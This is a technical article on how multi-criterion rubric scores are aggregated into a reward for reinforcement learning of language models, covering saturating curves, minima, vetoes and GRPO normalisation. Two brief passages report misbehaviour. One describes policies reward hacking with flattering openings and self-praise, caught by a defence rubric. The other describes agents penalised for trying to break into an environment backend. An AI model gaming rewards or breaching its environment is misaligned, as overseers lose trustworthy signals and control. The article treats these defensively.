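# Diminishing returns when several reward criteria are combined: saturating and other non-linear totals, and whether they balance what a model learns

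## How several scores become one reward, and the proposal to add diminishing returns

After the first stage of training, developers usually train large language models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. For an arithmetic problem, a single comparison with the right answer can supply the reward. A research report or a reply to a patient has several qualities that matter, such as accuracy, safety and brevity, so developers score it on each.

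A criterion is a quality that gets its own score. A rubric is a list of criteria with weights, and the judge is the model that scores each response on every criterion. The training algorithm needs one number per response, so an aggregation function combines the separate scores. The shape of that function affects which qualities the policy is rewarded for improving.

### From a rubric to a training signal

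Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the common form of the arrangement. In their medical and scientific training sets, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for every prompt. A judge, in their case OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

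Here c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and w is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes scores from long and short rubrics comparable. The weight is 1.0 for a criterion labelled essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

This is a weighted sum, also called linear aggregation. It allows compensation, meaning that success on some criteria makes up for failure on others. With the weights above, an answer that misses an essential criterion but meets one important and one optional criterion earns as much as an answer that meets the essential criterion but misses the other two, which is probably not what the person who labelled it "essential" intended.

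Gunjal and colleagues train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The method samples several responses to the same prompt, sixteen in their experiments, and compares each reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely, and responses below it less likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with four responses whose rewards are 1.0, 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.414. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and 0.91, which set the direction and strength of the update. The response that scored 0.5 becomes slightly less likely, because advantages depend only on differences within the group and 0.5 is below this group's average.

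### Two responses with the same total

Suppose a judge scores two responses from 0 to 1 on accuracy and clarity. The first is fully accurate but nearly unreadable, so it scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for clarity. The second scores 0.6 on both. If each criterion has a weight of one, both responses total 1.2. In a GRPO group with only these two responses, both rewards would equal the group average, so the policy would learn nothing from the comparison.

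Other ways of combining the scores break the tie. A developer can take the square root of each score before adding. The square root is a saturating function, meaning that its curve rises but gradually flattens. Moving a score from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 0.10 to the reward, while moving it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds about 0.05. A cruder method is to cap each score at 0.7, which counts gains in full up to that point and ignores any beyond it. Taking the minimum goes furthest, because the reward then depends only on the lowest score.

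| Aggregation function | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Sum of square roots | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Sum with a cap of 0.7 per criterion | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In the middle column, the lopsided response is slightly clearer, and its plain sum is now higher than the even response's. The square-root totals are almost equal (1.548 against 1.549), so a developer who uses them is accepting a loss of at most about 0.1 in total score for evenness in this region. The even response still scores much higher under the cap and the minimum. "Diminishing returns" can therefore mean anything from a mild preference for balance to a near-total one.

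The square-root and capped totals are separable, meaning they transform each score on its own and then add the results. The minimum is not separable, because a gain in accuracy raises the minimum only while accuracy is the lower of the two scores.

The training method also affects how strongly the preference influences the policy. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, two different totals in a group of two always give advantages of +1 and −1, whichever of the three non-linear totals is used. The spacing between totals affects the advantages in larger groups, or when the trainer only subtracts the mean. *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai's technical report on its language model of that name, gives a formula that only subtracts the mean for training on agent tasks. With that formula, the even response in the example would get an advantage of 0.05 from the square roots, 0.15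 from the cap and 0.20 from the minimum.

### The Rubicon proposal

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues proposed diminishing returns in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (August 2025), as part of a framework they named Rubicon. The work came from Inclusion AI, a group at the Chinese company Ant Group. The framework uses more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, by language models or by both together. Each criterion has a description, a weight and an ordered set of score tiers. On the rubric for plain narrative style, for example, the judge scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5 each.

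The tiers matter because diminishing returns need either graded scores or a curve applied to the combined score of a whole group of yes-or-no criteria. A single yes-or-no criterion scores only 0 or 1, so applying a function to it can at most change its weight. Taking the square root of each score would leave the reward of Gunjal and colleagues unchanged, because the square roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1.

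Huang and colleagues treat the weighted sum as a baseline and list four methods that go beyond it. A veto cancels the reward from all other criteria when a response fails a critical one. Saturation-aware aggregation reduces the reward for further gains on a criterion past a threshold, which is meant to encourage balanced improvement across criteria. Pairwise interaction modelling lets two criteria reinforce or counteract each other, so the effect of improving on one depends on the score on the other. Targeted reward shaping stretches the differences among high scores to keep a usable training signal where good responses would otherwise score nearly the same.

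Saturation and shaping can have opposite effects. Squaring is a simple way to stretch the top of a scale, and if a developer squares each score in the earlier example before adding, the lopsided response gets 1.04 and the even one 0.72. If the developer stretches the finished total instead, the responses stay in the same order and only the spacing between them changes. Huang and colleagues do not specify which of these they do, or how they decide whether a criterion should get a flattening or a steepening curve.

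Huang and colleagues describe only the veto in detail. In early training runs, the policy learned to exploit particular criteria for reward without writing better answers, a failure known as reward hacking. The team examined responses with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks and wrote a defence rubric to catch them. The rubric flags responses that open by praising the user's question or that include praise of their own quality ("this is a high-quality response"). Any flagged response gets zero, whatever its other merits. Huang and colleagues say the rubric made longer and more stable training possible, but they give no figures for a run without it.

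After reinforcement learning on a little over 5,000 examples, the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 70.50 over seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following, up 5.2 points from 65.29. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters, averaged 68.08. The trained model gained 13 points on Judgemark V2, which tests how well a model judges creative writing, and an average of 3.9 points on the other six benchmarks. One of those six, IFEval, tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and the score on it fell by 1.85 points. The average on a separate set of reasoning benchmarks changed little, from 73.80 to 73.37, but it includes a gain of about 4 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and a loss of about 4 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

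These numbers are no evidence for saturation, because the comparison with the base model changes the rubrics, the filtering of training data, the two-stage schedule, the defence rubric and the aggregation function all at once. Isolating the effect of the aggregation function would take a second run with the same rubrics and data but a plain weighted sum, which Huang and colleagues do not report. They also publish no formula for the saturation function or the pairwise terms, and no ablation (a repeat of the training with one component removed) of either. They do vary the writing style and, in a test of conflicting rubric types, the kind of rubric.

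The survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) classifies Rubicon's aggregation as "structure-aware" and describes its rules as hand-crafted. Its other examples are a reward given only if the response meets every criterion (conjunctive aggregation), and one where the reasoning process is checked only after the factual outcome is verified. A developer can also give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single overall score without writing any formula, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. The judge may then apply diminishing returns, a veto, or neither, and there is no formula to show which.

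### Two meanings of saturation

In Rubicon, saturation means that the reward curve flattens, so further gains earn less. Other writers call a criterion saturated when nearly all of the policy's current responses already meet it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a template for a language model that drafts rubrics, with an "anti-saturation" rule against criteria that every candidate response soon satisfies.

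In GRPO, a criterion that every response in the group meets adds the same amount to every reward, and the trainer removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean. No curve can change this, so the developer has to write a harder criterion or sample harder prompts. A flattening curve, by contrast, removes real differences between scores. Under a cap of 0.7, clarity scores of 0.75 and 0.95 add the same amount to the reward, and raising the cap restores the difference.

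Curves can also flatten unintentionally. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, examine judges whose raw score is the log-probability of answering "yes" to a criterion minus the log-probability of answering "no". Many systems convert this score into a probability with the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that is within one per cent of its limits at scores of −5 and +5. With the language model Mistral-7B as judge, Fan and colleagues found that responses that met a criterion scored about 22 higher, on average, than responses that did not. With a gap that large, most verdicts are very near 0 or 1, so the score works almost like a yes-or-no vote. Fan and colleagues argue that it saturates too early. This flattening reflects the judge's confidence, not whether the response has already done enough on that criterion.

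### What tools and developers use

Fan and colleagues describe linear aggregation as the default, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also writes the rubric reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training agents that write research reports, nests one weighted sum inside another. A judge grades each criterion from 0 to 4, and the weighted mean of those grades has a weight of 0.5 in the total reward, compared with 0.2 each for format and citation quality and 0.1 for tool use.

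Published rewards that depart from the sum mostly do so through abrupt cutoffs. *MetaRubric* (2026) normalises its weighted sum so that a response that meets every criterion scores 1, then clips the result, applies a cap for the whole response and multiplies by a quality factor. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers answers about images, gives weighted partial credit but withdraws it if the response falls into a known pitfall. *GroundingPI* (2026), which covers locating objects and text in images, subtracts penalties for duplicate, excessive and invalid predictions, then clips the total to between 0 and 1. Once the penalties have brought the total down to zero, this clipping prevents further errors from lowering the reward.

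A veto can be partial. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on tool-use tasks where the reward is normally the share of required criteria met, minus a term for prohibited content. If the model causes an unrequested side effect, the reward becomes a quarter of that share, minus 0.25. A complete solution then gets zero and an empty one gets −0.25, so doing the task well still raises the reward. An attempt to break into the environment's backend sets the reward to −0.25, however many criteria are met.

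Standard tools make hard cutoffs easy to build. OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit for training environments, describes a weighted sum, a gate that returns zero if a score is below a threshold, and a fail-fast sequence that stops at the first zero. In one example, code must compile and pass at least half of its tests to earn any reward. The reward is then 0.7 times the share of tests passed plus 0.3 times a style score. A program with a perfect style score that passes exactly half the tests gets 0.65, and one that passes slightly fewer gets zero. Above the cutoff the reward is linear, so a higher score on either tests or style can make up for a lower score on the other. The toolkit has no ready-made container for a saturating function, although a user could write one in a few lines.

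The use of thresholds predates rubric training. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes switching between two learned reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. Before training, the developers converted the selected scores from the 0-to-1 range back to an unbounded scale and standardised them.

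This is an extreme form of diminishing returns, because safety beyond 0.15 earns nothing on an untagged prompt. The rule doesn't favour balance, either. For the earlier pair, with helpfulness first and safety second, it gives the lopsided response 1.0 and the even one 0.6 on an untagged prompt, and 0.2 and 0.6 on a tagged one. The position of the threshold matters more here than its existence. The switch also creates a sudden step in the reward, so a response whose safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.16 can lose reward if its helpfulness score is below 0.14.

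Recent reports on large general-purpose models tend to be less specific about how scores are combined. *GLM-5* divides its general training into foundational correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality, and calls correctness a prerequisite for the rest, which suggests a gate. Its account of that stage describes a blend of rule-based checks, reward models and judges but gives no formula for it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rubric-guided training data and a policy that also acts as its own judge, but its account of the reward gives no aggregation function.

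*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) gives the full reward formula for a much smaller system, a 4-billion-parameter model that transcribes document pages. The reward has 34 components, 22 scores and 12 penalties, grouped into sixteen panels such as table content or formatting. The formula adds the weighted components within each panel and then takes a weighted average over the panels. A length gate multiplies seven of the content scores. It leaves them unchanged until the output is about 1.5 times as long as the reference text, then reduces them linearly to zero at about four times the length. Outputs that are too short keep at least 30% of their content credit. Apart from the gates, the total is a weighted sum.

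Rangapur and colleagues found that a term's influence can change even when its weight in such a sum is fixed. GRPO responds to differences within a group, so a term with a small weight can outweigh one with a large weight if its scores vary much more. Within ten steps of one run, formatting had become the biggest influence on how responses ranked. The table term lost half its influence, and the model got worse at tables.

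Their safeguard tracks how much each panel still varies within groups. When the running standard deviation drops below 0.05, the panel starts to lose weight, but never falls below 30% of its original weight. Low variation can mean that the model has mastered a criterion or that it fails it every time, so they can exempt a panel that has stopped varying because the model is stuck. They note that no set of weights produces a signal if every sampled transcription of a chart fails in the same way.

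## What the shape of the total does to the trade-off

A weighted sum pays the same for a gain wherever the score started, and a curved total does not. Write a separable total as

reward = w₁f(r₁) + w₂f(r₂) + … + wₙf(rₙ)

where r is the score on a criterion, w is its weight and f is a curve. A small gain on criterion i raises the reward by wᵢ·f′(rᵢ) per unit of score, where f′ is the slope of f. This product is the criterion's effective weight. If f is concave, meaning that its slope keeps falling, a criterion loses effective weight as its score rises.

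Suppose the total adds the square roots of two equally weighted scores, and a response scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for clarity. The slope of √r is 1/(2√r), so the effective weights are 0.53 for accuracy and 1.12 for clarity. Near that response, the reward behaves like a weighted sum that gives clarity about twice the weight of accuracy. If the clarity score rises to match the accuracy score, the effective weights become equal.

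### Curves for single criteria

The table lists six saturating curves and their slopes at three scores. The sigmoid is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), m is its midpoint, and k sets how sharply a curve bends.

| Curve | f(r) | f′(r) | Slope at 0.2 | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap (c = 0.7) | min(r, c) | 1 below c, 0 above | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Power (p = ½) | rᵖ | p·rᵖ⁻¹ | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
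| Logarithm | ln r | 1/r | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| Exponential (k = 3) | 1 − exp(−kr) | k·exp(−kr) | 1.65 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Sigmoid (k = 10, m = 0.5) | σ(k(r − m)) | k·σ·(1 − σ) | 0.45 | 2.50 | 0.18 |
| Log-sigmoid (k = 10, m = 0.5) | ln σ(k(r − m)) | k·(1 − σ) | 9.53 | 5.00 | 0.18 |

Only the ratios within a row matter for the trade-off, because multiplying the whole total by a constant doesn't change which responses are preferred. A gain at 0.2 counts about 2 times as much as a gain at 0.9 under the square root, 4.5 times as much under the logarithm, 8 times under this exponential curve and 53 times under this log-sigmoid.

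The sigmoid has diminishing returns only above its midpoint. Below the midpoint returns increase, so the same gain adds more than five times as much to the reward at 0.5 as at 0.2. If one criterion is at 0.2 and another at 0.5, a sigmoid reward pushes the policy towards improving the stronger one, which is the opposite of what a developer who wants balance intends. Taking the logarithm of the sigmoid fixes this, because the slope then falls as the score rises. The result can be read as the log-probability that the response meets the criterion. Its slope never exceeds k, whereas the slope of the plain logarithm grows without limit near zero.

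### Totals that tie the criteria together

In a non-separable total, the effective weight of one criterion also depends on the scores of the others. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) derive the effective weights of the geometric mean and the soft minimum in *C-MORAL*, a method for training language models to design molecules. In their robotics paper *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) give the two Tchebycheff formulas, which measure how far each score falls short of an ideal value z.

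| Total | Formula (higher is better) | Effective weight of criterion j |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean G | (r₁·r₂·…·rₙ)^(1/n) | G/(n·rⱼ) |
| Power mean M | ((r₁ᵖ + … + rₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p) | (M/rⱼ)^(1−p)/n |
| Soft minimum | −(1/k)·ln(Σ exp(−k·rᵢ)) | exp(−k·rⱼ)/Σ exp(−k·rᵢ) |
| Minimum | lowest rᵢ | 1 for the lowest score, 0 for the rest |
| Hard Tchebycheff | −max wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ) | wⱼ for the largest weighted shortfall, 0 for the rest |
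| Smooth Tchebycheff | −μ·ln(Σ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ)/μ)) | wⱼ times criterion j's share of the sum |
| Veto | another total T if the critical score is at least t, otherwise 0 | as in T above the threshold, 0 below it |

The power mean includes several of the other totals as special or limiting cases. It is the ordinary average at p = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p goes to 0 and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. The soft minimum covers a similar range, approaching the minimum as k increases. When accuracy scores 1.0 and clarity scores 0.2, clarity has 69% of the effective weight at k = 1, 98% at k = 5 and more than 99.9% at k = 10.

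The two tables differ less than they appear to. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so the geometric mean and the average of the logarithms rank responses in the same order. The soft minimum also ranks responses exactly as a sum of the curves 1 − exp(−kr) does, and so does the smooth Tchebycheff total if each criterion in the sum has its own k and weight. A power mean ranks them as a sum of powers does, with the sum's sign reversed if p is negative. Only the hard minimum, the hard Tchebycheff total and the veto produce orders that no separable total reproduces exactly. The other four still space rewards differently from the separable totals that match their order, and this matters to a training method that uses differences and averages of rewards.

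A hard minimum has two practical defects. First, it gives (0.6, 0.6) and (1.0, 0.6) the same reward, so it ignores an improvement in accuracy that doesn't lower the other score. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) breaks such ties by adding a thousandth of the weighted sum to a hard Tchebycheff total. Second, the direction of training jumps whenever a different criterion becomes the lowest. Murillo-González and colleagues report that these jumps can make training unstable, so they use a smooth version with a parameter μ. Near μ = 0, it matches the hard total and gives feedback from the worst criterion only. For large μ, it becomes a weighted sum, apart from a constant and a fixed factor. They found a fixed μ hard to tune because the scale of the scores shifts as the policy improves. Their controller therefore lowers μ while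 the criteria pull the policy in compatible directions and raises it when they conflict.

### One unit of effort, two criteria

Suppose a policy can divide a fixed effort between accuracy and clarity, and clarity costs twice as much. If a share e goes to accuracy, the scores are e for accuracy and 0.5(1 − e) for clarity. The best split depends on the total:

| Total | Best e | Scores (accuracy, clarity) | Raw total |
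|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Sum of square roots | 2/3 | (0.67, 0.17) | 0.83 |
| Sum of logarithms | 1/2 | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 1/3 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.67 |

Each step down the table makes the scores more even but lowers their raw total, and making them fully equal lowers it by a third. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a user loses when clarity is zero, which cannot be determined mathematically.

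Each curve should stop where clarity's effective weight is exactly twice accuracy's, because moving a little effort from accuracy to clarity loses one unit of accuracy for every half unit of clarity gained. With logarithms the effective weights are 1/r, so the policy stops when accuracy is twice clarity. With square roots the weights fall more slowly as scores rise, and accuracy ends up at four times clarity. The soft minimum fixes the difference between the scores instead of their ratio. Accuracy ends up ln 2/k above clarity, which is 0.07 at k = 10 and 0.69 at k = 1, so a small k allows considerable imbalance.

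A cap of 0.7 gives (0.70, 0.15), because the policy raises its score on the easier criterion until it reaches the cap. With a cap of 0.3, every value of e from 0.3 to 0.4 gives the same total, because both scores are at or above the cap.

Changing the weights of the plain sum does not produce these intermediate results. All effort goes to accuracy when the clarity weight is below 2 and to clarity when it is above 2, where the scores are (0, 0.5). At exactly 2, every split earns the same reward, so the reward does not keep the policy at an even split.

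### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

The outcome that maximizes the weighted sum jumps between extremes here because the achievable scores lie on a straight line. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes in which no criterion can improve without another getting worse, and its shape determines how the maximizing outcome changes with the weights.

If effort itself has diminishing returns, so that the scores are √e and √(1 − e), the front is a quarter circle that bulges outwards. The even point (0.71, 0.71) has a total of 1.41, against 1 at either end, so maximizing a plain sum already gives the balanced result. If effort instead does more when the policy concentrates it, with scores e² and (1 − e)², the front bows inwards. The even point (0.25, 0.25) then has a total of only 0.5, against 1 at either end, so maximizing the sum leads to an extreme.

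A mildly saturating total may not produce balance when the trade-off front bows inward. If a split e gives scores of e² and (1 − e)², the square roots add up to 1 at every split, so maximizing their sum favors none of them. The sum of the logarithms is highest at the even split. A developer who doesn't know how deeply the front bows can't tell in advance whether a given saturating function will balance the criteria.

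The usual reference on the limits of weighted sums is *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997). In the standard terms, defined in *ParetoChat* (2026), a point on the front is supported if it is best for some set of weights and unsupported otherwise. Unsupported points also occur when there are only a few candidates. Among responses scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the third is on the Pareto front but unsupported, because for any weights that add up to 1 it earns 0.4 and one of the others earns at least 0.5. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives a condition that rules out unsupported points. In terms of scores, the set of achievable outcomes, together with everything worse than them, must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

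Frommann tried 99 weightings on each of two fronts with known formulas. On the inward-bowed front, the weighted sum chose an endpoint every time. The Tchebycheff total selected points along nearly the whole front, while the points selected by a geometric mean of transformed scores clustered near the middle. On the outward-bulging front, the weighted sum still often chose an endpoint. The slopes of Frommann's curve imply that about half of the 99 weightings do this, because no interior part of the front is steep or flat enough to match them.

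Papers use "concave" and "convex" inconsistently for these fronts. Frommann minimises costs and calls a front concave when a sum picks only its ends. Gao and colleagues also call that front concave, but they maximise scores, and with scores on both axes the curve is convex. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also maximise in *GraphAllocBench*, a benchmark for allocating a city's resources, and call the smooth front of their easy baseline problem "convex". Before relying on either word, a reader has to check whether the paper maximises or minimises, and whether its sum picks only the ends of the front.

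Gao and colleagues claim that fronts between drug properties are typically of the troublesome kind, and that this is why a plain average sacrifices some properties. Their drawing of the front is an illustration, not a measurement.

### Balance within a response and balance on average

Language models sample their responses at random, which changes the shape of the Pareto front. A policy that gives the (1, 0) response half the time and the (0, 1) response the other half has average scores of (0.5, 0.5). Mixing responses in this way fills in any hollow in the front of average scores. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that weighted sums can therefore reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may randomise, a result they credit to earlier work. They also give a counterexample for deterministic policies.

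The averages don't show what each user receives, so they don't justify using a weighted sum. Every response in that half-and-half mixture fails one criterion completely, so the average of the responses' minimum scores is 0, even though the minimum of the average scores is 0.5. Averaging the scores before or after combining them gives the same result for a weighted sum, but the order can change the result for a curved total.

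*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) matches the two orders to different situations. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use, speed and delay, so it can apply its total to the averages. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares about the total for that one outcome. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that a concave total of averages promotes balance only in the averages. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is usually in the patient's position. For agents that act in many steps, the developer must also choose whether to apply the curve to each step or to the whole episode. If an agent scores (1, 0) on one step and (0, 1) on the next, the minimum is 0 at each step, but it is 1 if the trainer adds up the scores first.

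The training described so far gives each response its own reward and maximises the average, so a curved total applies to each response's scores before averaging. As a side effect, it penalises uneven quality between responses as well as between criteria. Under a square root, a policy that always scores 0.5 on a criterion earns 0.71, while one that alternates between 0 and 1 earns 0.5 on average.

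When the curve is applied to averages, the reward for one response depends on how the policy does overall, so training needs a different procedure. By the chain rule, a small improvement in the policy's average on criterion i raises the total by about wᵢ·f′(average of rᵢ) times the improvement. The trainer can use these factors as the weights in an ordinary weighted sum for each response, and update them as the averages change.

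Developers also usually penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that, under regularity conditions, such a penalty lets some weighting reach each point on the front, but evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced results. A small calculation illustrates the unevenness. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy makes each response's probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely at the start, β is 0.05 and the two weights add up to 1. The policy then gives the accurate response 50% of the time at an accuracy weight of 0.50, 88% at 0.55 and 98% at 0.60. Nearly the whole front lies within a narrow band of weights, which fits Qiu and colleagues' complaint that the weights in a weighted sum control the result poorly in some situations.

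Suppose the even response (0.4, 0.4) is added, equally likely at the start, and both weights are 0.5. Training on the weighted sum gives it 6% of the probability, compared with 88% for the weighted sum of square roots and more than 99.9% for the minimum. The policy trained on the weighted sum averages about 0.49 on each criterion, and the one trained on the minimum averages 0.40. An evaluation that reports the average score per criterion would therefore rank the weighted sum higher on both, even though over 90% of its responses score zero on one criterion.

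### Pass/fail scores

The claim that a curve can at most change the weight of a pass/fail criterion has a short proof. Any function of a score that takes only the values 0 and 1 satisfies

f(r) = f(0) + (f(1) − f(0))·r

because both sides equal f(0) at r = 0 and f(1) at r = 1. Put this into the total and it becomes

reward = constant + Σ wᵢ(f(1) − f(0))·rᵢ

which is a weighted sum again. If every criterion uses the same curve, all the weights change by the same factor. If the curves differ, the developer could have chosen the resulting weights directly. The constant drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The logarithm is the one case where the formula fails, since ln 0 is undefined, and adding a small number to each score first restores it.

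The result also holds for the policy as a whole, because the average reward is a constant plus a weighted sum of pass rates. Raising a criterion's pass rate by one percentage point adds the same amount to the average reward whether 5% or 95% of responses already meet it. A saturating curve can't redirect training towards a neglected criterion when it is applied to single verdicts, but it can when the developer applies it to a pass rate or to the share of a group of criteria that a response meets. For example, if the reward includes the square root of the share of four safety criteria met, the first one met adds 0.50 and the fourth adds 0.13.

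Non-separable totals do change pass/fail rewards, but they make returns increase rather than diminish. The minimum and the geometric mean both become conjunctive aggregation, which gives a reward only when every criterion passes. A soft minimum of four criteria with k = 5 adds 0.06 for the first pass, 0.08 for the second, 0.14 for the third and 0.73 for the last. A total that favours balance among graded scores therefore mostly rewards completing the set when scores are pass/fail, and it gives little guidance to a policy that rarely does so.

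### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. Part of a saturating function's effect is to shrink rewards by a common factor, and the division cancels that part.

Consider four responses to one prompt, which combine accuracy of 0.8 or 0.9 with clarity of 0.2 or 0.3.

| Scores (accuracy, clarity) | Advantage from sum | Advantage from sum of square roots |
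|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | −1.41 | −1.36 |

Within this prompt, the curve still has an effect after the division. A gain of 0.1 in accuracy adds as much to the sum as a gain of 0.1 in clarity, while taking square roots favors the clearer response over the more accurate one.

A saturating total does little to shift effort from prompts the policy has mastered to those it has not if the trainer uses standard GRPO, which divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its totals. Suppose two responses to a hard prompt score (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3), and two responses to an easy prompt score (0.7, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.9). The square-root totals differ by 0.46 on the hard prompt and by 0.22 on the easy one, so a trainer that only subtracts the mean would make updates about twice as large on the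 hard prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the responses to both prompts advantages of +1 and −1.

Dividing only after adding the scores also lets the criteria with the most varied scores dominate. *Decomposer* (2026) points this out for a system that turns music notation into programs, and Rangapur and colleagues found the same with formatting.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a method from the chipmaker NVIDIA, change the order. Their trainer standardises each criterion separately within the group, adds the results with any weights, and then standardises once more over the whole training batch to keep the size of updates stable:

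advantage = w₁(r₁ − mean₁)/sd₁ + … + wₙ(rₙ − meanₙ)/sdₙ

The motivating example for separate standardisation has two responses and two pass/fail criteria. Under GRPO, a pair with totals of 0 and 1 gets advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (not ±1, because the example uses the sample standard deviation). A pair with totals of 0 and 2 gets the same advantages, so passing both criteria gives no larger an advantage than passing one. With separate standardisation, the second pair gets −1.41 and +1.41.

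Another example from Liu and colleagues fails. In a group of three responses, two pass only the first criterion and one passes only the second, so all the totals are 1 and the model learns nothing under GRPO. They say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but their own formula gives zero when the criteria have equal weights, because each response's normalized scores on the two criteria are equal and opposite.

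The measured gains are modest but fairly consistent. On a tool-calling task with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy and 0% correct formatting. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Without the division, prompts whose responses differed only in format produced small updates.

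Their mathematics runs suggest that changing a reward's weight may have little effect. The runs gave one reward for correct answers and another, much easier to obtain, for staying under 4,000 tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many responses ran over the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers, which works like a veto on that one term, had a larger effect. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model had 55.4% accuracy, and 85.6% of its responses were too long.

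Standardising each criterion separately removes the main effect of saturation, which is to give the stronger criterion a lower weight. In the table of four responses, each criterion takes two values, so standardising turns them into +1 and −1 whatever curve the developer applied beforehand. The square roots therefore produce exactly the same advantages as the plain scores. With more varied scores, some curvature remains after standardising.

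Standardising pass/fail criteria within a group can even reverse diminishing returns, giving a nearly saturated criterion a larger effect per response than one that half the group passes. If a share p of the group passes, the gap between the standardised values of a pass and a fail is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The gap is 2 when half the group passes and 4.1 when fifteen of sixteen do. In the second case, the one failing response gets −3.9 for that criterion. Once every response passes, the criterion contributes nothing. The safeguard of Rangapur and colleagues works in the opposite direction, reducing a panel's weight when its scores stop varying.

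A developer who wants both can apply the curve after standardising. Gao and colleagues do this with a soft minimum of the standardised scores, because the geometric mean does not work with negative numbers. The soft minimum then gives the most weight to the criterion on which a response is weakest compared with its group, which need not be its lowest score. If a response has 0.90 for accuracy in a group that averages 0.95, and 0.30 for clarity in a group that averages 0.25, accuracy gets more weight. As written, the formula also gives −ln n to a response that is exactly average on all n criteria. Unless the trainer recentres the results, the group's mean is below zero and an average response becomes less likely.

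### Zeros, scales and noisy judges

Totals that strongly favour balance depend heavily on the lowest scores, so errors in those scores distort the total most. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. Frommann notes that the geometric mean avoided the ends of both fronts partly because one transformed score is zero at each end. In training, if every sampled response has a zero on some criterion, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even when the responses differ widely in their other scores.

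The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a common fix is to add a small constant ε to each score before taking the log. The size of ε determines much of the trade-off. With ε = 0.01, raising a score from 0 to 0.1 adds 2.40 to the reward, and raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 2.22. With ε = 0.1, the same steps add 0.69 and 1.70.

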